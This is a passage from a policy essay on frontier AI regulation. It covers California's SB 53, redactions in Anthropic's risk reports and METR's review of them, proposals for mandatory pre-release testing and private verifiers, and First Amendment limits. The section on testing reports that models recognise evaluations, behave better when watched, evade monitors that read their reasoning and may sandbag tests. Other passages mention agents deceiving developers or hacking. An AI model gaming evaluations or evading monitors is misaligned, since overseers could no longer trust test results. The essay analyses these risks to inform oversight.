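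If managers decide against reporting, the engineers' options depend on their jobs. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, provided they have reasonable cause for concern and go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. It does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. Large companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the complaint probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A product engineer who notices the false logs has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

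SB 53 does not require developers to report every alarming event to the Office. They must report the theft of a frontier model's parameters only if it results in death or bodily injury, so they would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied a model if no one was hurt. They also would not have to report an agent that broke into another company and did $20 million of damage, unless it had deceived its developer in the way described above.

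### How much should the public see?

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of a risk assessment. A description of how a model found a software flaw may help someone exploit it, test results can reveal to a rival which research succeeded, and records of misuse contain what users typed. SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The statute does not list privacy as a ground for redaction, so protection for personal data comes from those other laws.

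The developer makes the redactions itself. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not provide for routine checks of the redactions, though an attorney general investigating the company could presumably demand the unredacted version.

Reports to the state receive much broader protection from disclosure than published documents. California's public-records exemption covers entire incident reports, not only their sensitive lines, and never expires. New York's law also exempts its reports from public-records requests. The California legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold a report while a flaw remains unfixed, but a poor one years after the developer has fixed it.

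A better reason for secrecy is that a company is more likely to report a borderline case if the report will not be on the news the next day. American aviation also relies on confidential reporting. NASA collects reports of near misses from pilots and others, removes the names and publishes the individual accounts so that other people can learn from them. California will publish only aggregates. Because there are so few frontier developers, removing the names would not always hide who was involved, so individual accounts of AI incidents might also need to be delayed. But other developers and outside researchers would still learn much more from a delayed account than from a total.

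### Does disclosure work?

It is too early to judge the laws by their results, because two of the three have not taken effect and California's first summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The strongest evidence that the law needs to require disclosure is the California legislature's finding in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

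The clearest sign of enforcement is an investigation that may not rest on SB 53. At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. One of the incidents concerned Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) refers to compliance with "California laws" without naming SB 53. The investigation at least shows how officials can use a general power to demand more information than a company has made public.

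Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, and METR has reviewed several parts of them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR doubted that survey answers of the kind Anthropic relied on were well calibrated. METR also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

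Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, both revised the company's threshold for automated research and judged its models against it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers.

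Anthropic's statement was therefore true, but a year at that rate would fall only about eleven days short of two years' progress at the earlier rate. A reader of the public report could not have known how close the company was to its own threshold. METR concluded, as quoted by NDTV, that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". By November, Anthropic had disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had crossed the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall pace.

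This doesn't show that Anthropic broke California's law. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor in Illinois who checked "less than a factor of 2" against 1.97 might well have approved the claim. The episode is still good evidence against relying on publication alone, because the understatement came to light through private data that Anthropic voluntarily gave outsiders and that no state law required it to share.

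Even then, Anthropic's redactions kept most of the strongest evidence private. To limit the damage, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. The redactions still distorted the public argument by leaving outsiders to dispute the less important evidence. Rodriguez recounts that the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the benchmark scores fitted an acceleration of only 1.4 times, if one large training run had caused a single jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that had not been redacted.

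Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for its safety policy, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He gives commercial sensitivity as a reason for them, in addition to the stated aim of not speeding up other developers. Because both reasons support the same redactions, outsiders cannot tell how much was hidden for safety and how much for profit. A government official or an evaluator with a duty of confidentiality could review the redacted material without publishing it.

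The terms of an evaluator's access matter as much as the access itself. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they supply model access and usage credits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review done in October, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism, and readers never learn of the reviews a company suppresses.

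### Should the law stop at transparency?

The best argument for transparency rules is that they produce the evidence needed to write better rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others (2026), calls the choice between acting too early and waiting too long an "evidence dilemma". SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. Several of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives the incident reports, so they have a stake in the subject.

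Transparency laws also restrict liberty very little, although developers may object that they compel speech. If the dangers turn out to be exaggerated, the laws will have wasted some of the companies' staff time. A licensing system based on the same mistake could keep useful models off the market for years and would be much harder to dismantle.

That is a strong argument for starting with transparency, but Ziosi and colleagues write that California should go further than SB 53. They want the state to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

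Anthropic now favours mandatory testing and a power to block releases, arguing that a company can disclose a danger and release the model anyway. Anthropic might gain from a testing rule, since it already pays for extensive testing and some competitors may not. But the text of SB 53 plainly leaves this gap, because a developer that publishes a lax framework and follows it has complied.

SB 53 may even encourage lax frameworks. A company can be fined for breaking a specific promise, such as a pledge to pause internal use of a model that exceeds a stated score, but it is hard to fine for breaking a vague one. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A regulator could counter this by setting a minimum level of detail, and *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

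Transparency is therefore probably not enough for the most dangerous abilities, and METR's experience suggests that the least burdensome improvement is a right of inspection. A state could send a qualified evaluator, bound by confidentiality and not subject to a company veto, to examine private data and check whether the published account was fair. The state would not need to take over the decision to release a model. But inspection would give officials valuable secrets that a hacker or a careless employee could expose.

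### Fifty state laws or one national rule?

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The aim is to avoid "50 discordant State" standards, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also directs the US attorney general to set up a Justice Department AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court.

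An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override one by statute, which is called preemption, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI safety, so the task force can point to little federal law that SB 53 could conflict with. It could argue instead that California is unconstitutionally regulating commerce in other states. That argument would be difficult to win because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's rules on housing pigs whose meat is sold in the state, even though most of the farmers were elsewhere.

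The policy argument for a single national rule is stronger than the legal one. The same model serves every state, so the strictest state's rule becomes the rule for the whole country, and voters in Ohio have no say in what California's lawmakers decide. The federal government also holds intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons programmes that no state agency has. California accepts this reasoning within its own borders, where SB 53 bars cities and counties from writing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

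The state frontier AI laws are fairly similar. California and New York use the same compute and revenue thresholds, Illinois uses the same revenue threshold, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet all three general deadlines. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the result as a de facto national standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which they probably would not have done if a third statute had been a serious burden. The complaint that companies face fifty different rules is stronger for state laws on hiring software or chatbots, which vary much more.

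Supporters of state law mainly fear that Congress will remove the existing rules and put nothing in their place. Their precedent is a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 with no federal safety duties in exchange. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, justified SB 53 partly by "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Bonta has opposed three federal attempts at preemption, yet he also joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models. These positions are consistent, because a federal law can set minimum standards without preventing states from adopting stricter ones.

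Even a good federal law could leave a gap if its preemption clause took effect too soon. Suppose the law cancelled state laws on the day it was signed and gave an agency eighteen months to write replacement rules. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the company would make as much progress in those eighteen months as previously took about three years, with no reporting duty in force.

SB 53 already has a way to avoid this. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal standard for incident reporting that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard, and California treats any breach of it as a breach of state law. If the federal standard later falls below that level, the Office must withdraw the designation, and California's rule applies again. New York has a similar option but still requires a copy of each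 report. Both arrangements cover only incident reports. Congress could apply the same principle to safety frameworks and audits by displacing each state duty only once an equivalent federal duty is in force and letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duty.

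## Should testing before release be mandatory, and who could block a model?

Under a transparency law, a developer can publish an alarming test result and release the model the same day. Four American proposals from 2026 would address at least part of this problem by having outsiders examine the most capable models. They come from Anthropic, OpenAI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. None of the proposals would leave developers as the only judges of their own work, but they differ on who else should judge it and whether a bad result should stop a release.

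### From the first test to the appeal

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model it has trained could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff first switch off the safeguards and measure how much expert help the model gives, which is roughly what someone who stole the parameters would get. Then they switch the safeguards on and try to get past them. Suppose they find that the model is dangerous without safeguards, and they get past the safeguards in 4 of 2,000 attempts. The developer decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.

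An outside evaluator now checks that decision, and it needs more than a login to do so. Anthropic's framework would entitle the evaluator to the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the company's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets but could otherwise publish almost anything, including complaints about the company's conduct during the review. A company would then not have the kind of veto that Anthropic had over METR's October review.

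If the evaluator thinks 4 successes in 2,000 attempts is too many, whether the model has failed still depends on the legal standard. The standard in Obernolte and Trahan's (2026) discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor applying it would have to estimate both the value of a general-purpose technology to everyone who might use it and the chance of a pandemic. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* instead proposes that the government publish minimum standards. If a standard allowed one success per 1,000 attempts, this model would clearly exceed the limit. The limit might be badly chosen, but the developer would know what it had to meet.

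If a model fails, the mildest remedy is to strengthen its safeguards and test it again. Officials could also limit the model to vetted customers, fine the developer or bar the release. Developers need a way to appeal, because even a good test will raise many false alarms. Suppose 5 of every 100 frontier models are too dangerous to release, and the test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the developers facing a block will have a safe model. The test is still worth having, since it cuts the number of dangerous releases from 5 to 0.5, but when it flags a model, the first step should usually be a review by someone else.

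### Who would decide?

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have the government test the most capable AI models before public release but leave the release decision to developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would evaluate the models once it had the staff. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. After deciding, the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in the statute, the developer could release the model without penalty.

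OpenAI has an obvious interest in that arrangement. A deadline protects developers from an agency that blocks models by being slow, but a government that wanted weak oversight could also get it by leaving posts unfilled, without repealing anything. OpenAI does want enforceable consequences for companies that break their safety obligations, and it would forbid federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems.

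Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have private verifiers licensed by CAISI do the examination. Developers with revenue above $500 million would need an audit every six months of whether they follow their safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. A developer that refused access or failed to hire a verifier would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply. However, the draft does not list inadequate safeguards as a violation. The developer would have to tell CAISI what it intends to do about the verifier's criticisms and attach the verifier's opinion of that plan. The draft sets no clear penalty for a developer that intends to do nothing, though later regulations might add one.

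In July the sponsors moved these provisions into a separate bill, which Obernolte (2026) introduced as the *FRONTIER Act*. It reserves licensed verifiers for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Developers in a lower tier get a yearly compliance audit. The verifier sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot suppress it. The review explicitly covers models that only the company's own staff use. The bill lets the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophe.

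That leaves a wide gap between a bad report and an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted private verification, welcomed the bill but asked for the government to have tools to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

ARI's plan is the strictest. Government examiners would test the models, and a standing team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would inspect each company's practices. Every safety framework would have to state in advance when the company would stop developing or releasing a model. If the adequacy of a safeguard were in dispute, the company would have to pause until the dispute was resolved. Under OpenAI's plan, the model would be released even if CAISI and the developer disagreed. ARI's default is safer if officials are honest and competent, but it would let a hostile official hold up a model just by disputing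 a safeguard.

| Proposal | Who examines | Can anyone stop a release? | Internal use | Guards against favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer, then an independent evaluator | Optional agency power, possibly only through a court | Risk reports include substantially riskier internal models | Same standard for equally capable models; fast court review |
| OpenAI | CAISI before release; certified assessors periodically | No; the developer decides | Periodic assessments | No power to block; a fixed deadline; several sources of expertise |
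| ARI | Government examiners, later joined by private ones | Yes, subject to the courts | Yes, on the same terms as public release | Criteria in statute; rotation of examiners; review of conflicting findings |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed private verifiers | No express power in its frontier-safety provisions | Safety framework must address it | Conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers |
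| FRONTIER Act | Auditors for large developers; licensed verifiers as well for very large ones | Only by emergency order | Yes, for very large developers | As in the draft, plus a yearly federal report on verifiers' independence |

### How Anthropic would restrain the regulator

Anthropic firmly holds that developers should undergo evaluation, but it presents the power to block a model as a set of options for legislators. An agency could act if required reports or evaluations were missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the result, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

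One option is to let the agency act only on those violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. An official with a grudge against a company would then have to point to a missing report, an inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk that the developer or the evaluator had found, and could not block the company's model merely by calling it dangerous. But an agency that knew from intelligence sources that a model was dangerous could not block it on that basis either if the developer and a lenient evaluator had both cleared it. It could only challenge how the evaluation was done, for example by questioning the evaluator's qualifications or access. How well the restriction works therefore depends on the evaluators. Obernolte's bill contains a useful supplement to it, a power for officials to order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example to see whether somebody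 else can reproduce the findings.

Another option is to require the agency to sue for any remedy, so that a judge decides. A judge is harder to pressure than an agency head and has to give reasons, but going to court causes delay. Anthropic suggests fast-tracked cases, or provisional orders that expire if no court upholds them. Going to court first seems right for a ban on future releases, where waiting does the public little harm. It works badly when a developer is about to publish an open-weight model, because the judgment could come too late.

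Anthropic would also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and to disregard anything about a developer unrelated to its evaluation record or its models' dangerous abilities. Bank Mellat won its case in Britain on this principle. Anthropic stands to gain from such a rule, since the June 2026 order covered two of its models, but so does any other developer. Deciding which models are equivalent is the hard part. Two models with the same hacking score can have very different safeguards, and a regulator looking for an excuse to treat two models differently will find some difference between them. Published test results would make a bad excuse easier to spot.

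Anthropic's plan does not require an outside review before each release. The outside evaluator reviews the company's latest risk report, which appears every six months. A developer could therefore get a clean review and release a much more capable model the following week, relying on its own tests. OpenAI's plan is stricter about timing because CAISI would test the model before release. Combining OpenAI's timing with Anthropic's remedies would be better than either plan alone.

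### Europe's version

The European Union already has powers that are still being debated in the United States. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

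The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents and then examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

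Even so, the EU does not license models. The developer evaluates the model itself, sends in the paperwork and releases the model, and the AI Office intervenes afterwards if it has grounds. The rules also focus on models placed on the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research can stay largely outside them. ARI's plan and the *FRONTIER Act* are better on this point.

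The Commission's "digital omnibus" of November 2025 proposed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, but kept the August 2026 date for these powers. Outsiders cannot easily judge how vigorously the AI Office is using them, because the Act does not require it to announce when it demands information. A recall would be much more visible, but it would be effective only for a model that runs on its developer's computers.

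### What can a test show?

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one. Take a test of safeguards in which every attack fails. If the true chance of success is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives the largest p that the result leaves reasonably open:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If testers attack a model 3,000 times and fail every time, the true success rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, if people with bad intentions make 100,000 attempts in a year, about 100 of those attempts could succeed. Real attackers also share what works, so the testers' attempts are not a fair sample of theirs.

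The calculation assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would anywhere else. That assumption is getting weaker. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reported increased signs that the model knew when it was under evaluation. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, then:

observed failure rate = true failure rate × share of tests not recognised

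Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing would be 0.2%, so evaluators running 500 tests should expect one failure instead of ten, and could easily see none. They cannot simply correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything that reveals it. Evaluators would normally look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning, but according to the same system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was in some tests better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

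The problem is worst for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent will disobey its instructions when nobody seems to be watching. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. Evaluators can partly guard against this by training a copy of the model on the task and seeing whether its score jumps.

Developers also keep improving their models after release, so a clean test result for the old version may mean little for the new one. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and Obernolte's bill would have officials define a "substantial modification" within 180 days of enactment. A definition that includes minor updates would overwhelm evaluators, but one limited to large changes would let a developer get a modest model through and then improve it in small steps without another evaluation.

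For these reasons, a single test before release is a poor basis for trust. Evaluators based inside a company can compare test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. This favours the continuous assessment in the *FRONTIER Act* and ARI's resident examiners. Testing before release is still worth requiring because it will catch some dangerous models, and catching a dangerous open-weight model after release is too late.

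### Who is qualified to do the testing?

Hardly anyone is qualified yet to test models independently. Anthropic concedes that a mature field of independent evaluators does not exist, ARI judges that there is no healthy market for them, and OpenAI would delay mandatory testing until CAISI is ready. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, the duty to hire a licensed verifier begins a year after the government first licenses one that can take on a client, so the duty never begins if no organisation qualifies. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers has a similar exception for a company that looks for a qualified outside evaluator and cannot find one.

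The testing workload looks manageable. If eight developers each released four important models a year, CAISI would have 32 to test. At six weeks each, that is 192 weeks of testing, or about four teams working all year, plus a few more for months when several companies release models at once. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, but it would also give the agency 27 duties. If a quarter of the money went to testing, each model would get about $780,000. Staffing is more likely than money to be the constraint, since anyone able to do this work can earn far more at the companies being tested. The draft would therefore let CAISI pay technical staff well above normal government rates.

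Private evaluators also create a risk of what Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the evaluator that will ask the least of them. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a serious danger, a developer that can try three and use the most favourable report has a 49% chance of getting a dangerous model through (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). If two evaluators must both clear the model, the chance falls to 4%. The real benefit would be smaller, since evaluators who use the same methods will tend to miss the same things.

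Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in the most important cases. ARI would go further by passing fees through a fund run by the regulator, capping the share of revenue a verifier could get from any one developer, and rotating examiners. In the final phase of its plan, each developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another.

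That last rule matters because there are so few clients. With six developers and four verifiers, each verifier would have only one or two clients and a strong financial reason not to offend them. If each developer had two verifiers for each of the five kinds of risk ARI lists, there would be 60 engagements, or 15 per verifier, spread across all six developers. Losing one client would then cost a verifier about a sixth of its income.

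The House bills are weaker here. They forbid conflicts of interest, but the developer still picks its verifier. They also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, no sensible firm would take the job, since one mistake could bankrupt it. ARI accepts limited protection while government examiners do the same work, but would withdraw it once the public depends on the private verifier's judgment, which seems right.

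### Is it like certifying an aircraft?

Supporters of mandatory testing often point to aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers, and it can ground the whole fleet afterwards. Flying under its oversight is one of the safest ways to travel, and few people think these powers violate Boeing's liberty.

The comparison with aviation is weaker on testing than on powers. Aircraft engineers know what a wing is for and how metal fails. Their guidelines call for any failure that would destroy an airliner to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours, and they can support such a figure by combining the measured failure rates of separate parts. Nobody can break a language model into parts with known failure rates. Unlike a wing, a model may also behave better when it is being inspected. Aviation's rules also rest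 on lessons from a century of crashes, and nobody wants to develop rules for AI by learning from pandemics.

The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and its own staff did not fully understand a new piece of flight-control software. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and the FAA then kept it grounded for 20 months. An AI regulator that relied entirely on developers and their chosen auditors could make the same mistake, which is a good argument for ARI's rule that the government always does some of the examinations itself. The crashes also show why a regulator needs to be able to withdraw a product that passed its tests.

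### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, whose paper on regulating companies instead of models came up earlier, objects that licensing a general-purpose technology concentrates too much power. Unlike an office that licenses aircraft, one that licenses frontier AI would have power over a tool that people use to write, study, run businesses and organise politically. It could favour the companies it already knew, or demand changes unrelated to preventing catastrophe.

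In a 2025 paper on private governance, Ball proposed instead that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers that chose to be certified by one of them would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competing bodies could update their methods faster than an agency could, and no single official would control the technology. Obernolte and Trahan adopted Ball's private verifiers but made verification compulsory for the biggest companies and gave the protection from lawsuits to the verifiers.

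Fathom makes a similar case for competition, arguing that the technology is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. It wants verifiers to answer for real-world outcomes, and the government to revoke the licences of those whose work proves inadequate. That is a sound way to discipline lift inspectors, but it works much less well for catastrophes, which should be so rare that a careless verifier could operate for years before anything went wrong. Officials would have to judge verifiers by the quality of their work, and would need their own experts to do so.

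Private verification also moves the power Ball worries about without removing it. A government that can revoke a verifier's licence can pressure the verifier, and the public might never find out. ARI adds that the current administration is already regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. If that is right, developers already face an informal power to block, with no published standard and no appeal, and refusing to create a formal power would not free them from it.

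Ball's objection is strong against a general licence, under which every company would need an official's approval before releasing a frontier model. It is much weaker against a power that only a court can use and that covers a handful of companies and a few named dangers. The *FRONTIER Act* shows that a law can separate the two. It would require large developers to register and pay a fee before operating a frontier model, but it states no ground on which officials could refuse a complete registration.

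### What could Congress pass?

The *FRONTIER Act* looks unlikely to become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, when the bill would expire. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote on a combined package in December. Most other parts of the original draft had cleared the House Science Committee, but the frontier-safety bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft from industry, civil-society and labour groups.

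The next Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' new majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Trahan is rewriting the bill to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. She published an outline on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text still had not been published.

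A Senate bill usually needs 60 votes, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development slowed, thinks a bill could probably get 60 Senate votes but that an override would be very hard without weakening it.

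Losing Obernolte's support would therefore hurt the bill, since it needs Republican votes more than stricter clauses. The parts most likely to pass are those that already have support on both sides. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat quoted by Saxena, said both the large developers and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. A standing power to block models would be harder to win support for, because neither OpenAI nor the House bills propose one.

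Congress could fund CAISI more easily. Wiblin suggests attaching the money to a bill that a president can hardly veto, such as a government funding bill or the annual defence bill. Funding would not oblige any developer to submit a model for testing, but Congress could provide it while the argument over blocking continues. OpenAI's plan and both House bills also rely on the Commerce Department having experts who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

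## When does free-speech law limit the regulation of AI models?

If Congress passes a frontier AI law, developers can challenge it under the First Amendment, which forbids the government, but not companies, to abridge the freedom of speech. Anthropic may train Claude to refuse a question, but a law requiring it to refuse could be unconstitutional. Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks the most important legal questions in AI now all concern the First Amendment, and wants lawyers to get beyond the slogan "code is speech". The slogan covers only the code or weights (the trained parameters) that a developer publishes. A model's answers, a user's right to receive them, and a company's statements about its own safety raise separate questions.

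The test a court applies often decides a free-speech case. The court first decides whether the rule regulates speech at all. A rule that regulates only conduct needs a rational basis, which nearly every law has. If a rule restricts or compels speech because of its content, the court normally applies strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it seldom can. Intermediate scrutiny applies to most rules on commercial speech, and to rules on conduct that restrict speech only incidentally. Such rules must serve a substantial interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

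### Code and weights

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and posting it online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and the State Department refused permission for both. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people can read, to communicate ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again, as *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts. The opinion is the most famous precedent for treating code as speech,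 but because it was withdrawn, it is not binding on any court.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000), from the Sixth Circuit in Ohio, does have legal force. The court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but it called for intermediate scrutiny of laws regulating it because code also makes machines do things. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

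Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that model weights deserve less protection than source code because even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of numbers, and the weights are mainly used to instruct a computer. People can learn about a model by studying its weights, but Rozenshtein argues that this alone doesn't make the weights speech, just as a padlock isn't speech even if the best way to explain it is to hand it to someone, an example he takes from the legal scholar Orin Kerr.

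The best reply is that nobody can read the grooves of a record either, yet a ban on selling records would restrict speech. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this point, saying that the government could not ban a video game by calling it unreadable machine code. On this view, a ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, but most of them use models on a company's servers and would lose nothing. That is true of most users, but not of a researcher who wants to study the model's internal workings or a newspaper that will not send its sources' documents to an AI company.

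### A model's answers and the people who read them

A language model has no free-speech rights, but free-speech law may still protect its answers because people have a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The court relied on the rights of the American readers, not those of the foreign senders. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) applies this right to AI. Barthold also compares a developer's choice of training data and guardrails to a social network's decisions about which posts to show, which the Supreme Court treated as editorial judgement in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

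The argument from readers' rights is stronger than the argument from developers' rights. In *Moody*, the justices did not rule on algorithms that only follow users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a decision that a company leaves to an AI tool is still the company's own expression. A similar question arises for AI models, because developers choose how to train a model but do not choose its individual answers.

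The first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech did not decide the question. A mother sued Character Technologies, which runs chatbots that imitate fictional characters, after her teenage son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed and was "not prepared to hold", at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The free-speech group FIRE (2025) supported an appeal in a brief to the Florida court, warning that without protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case then settled, so it established very little.

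Private lawsuits could also restrict what AI models say. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers and predicts that broad liability would lead companies to limit their models' answers.

The argument from readers' rights applies less well to AI agents than to chatbots. The Knight Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines an agent whose owner tells it only to "take down" politicians who want to regulate AI. The agent picks the targets, words and images, so it is hard to say whose expression they are. When an agent breaks into a company's network, it sends commands to a computer, and there may be no reader. A person, however, reads biological advice and then acts on it. Rules on hacking ability should therefore be easier to defend in court than rules on biological advice, even though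 a pandemic could kill far more people.

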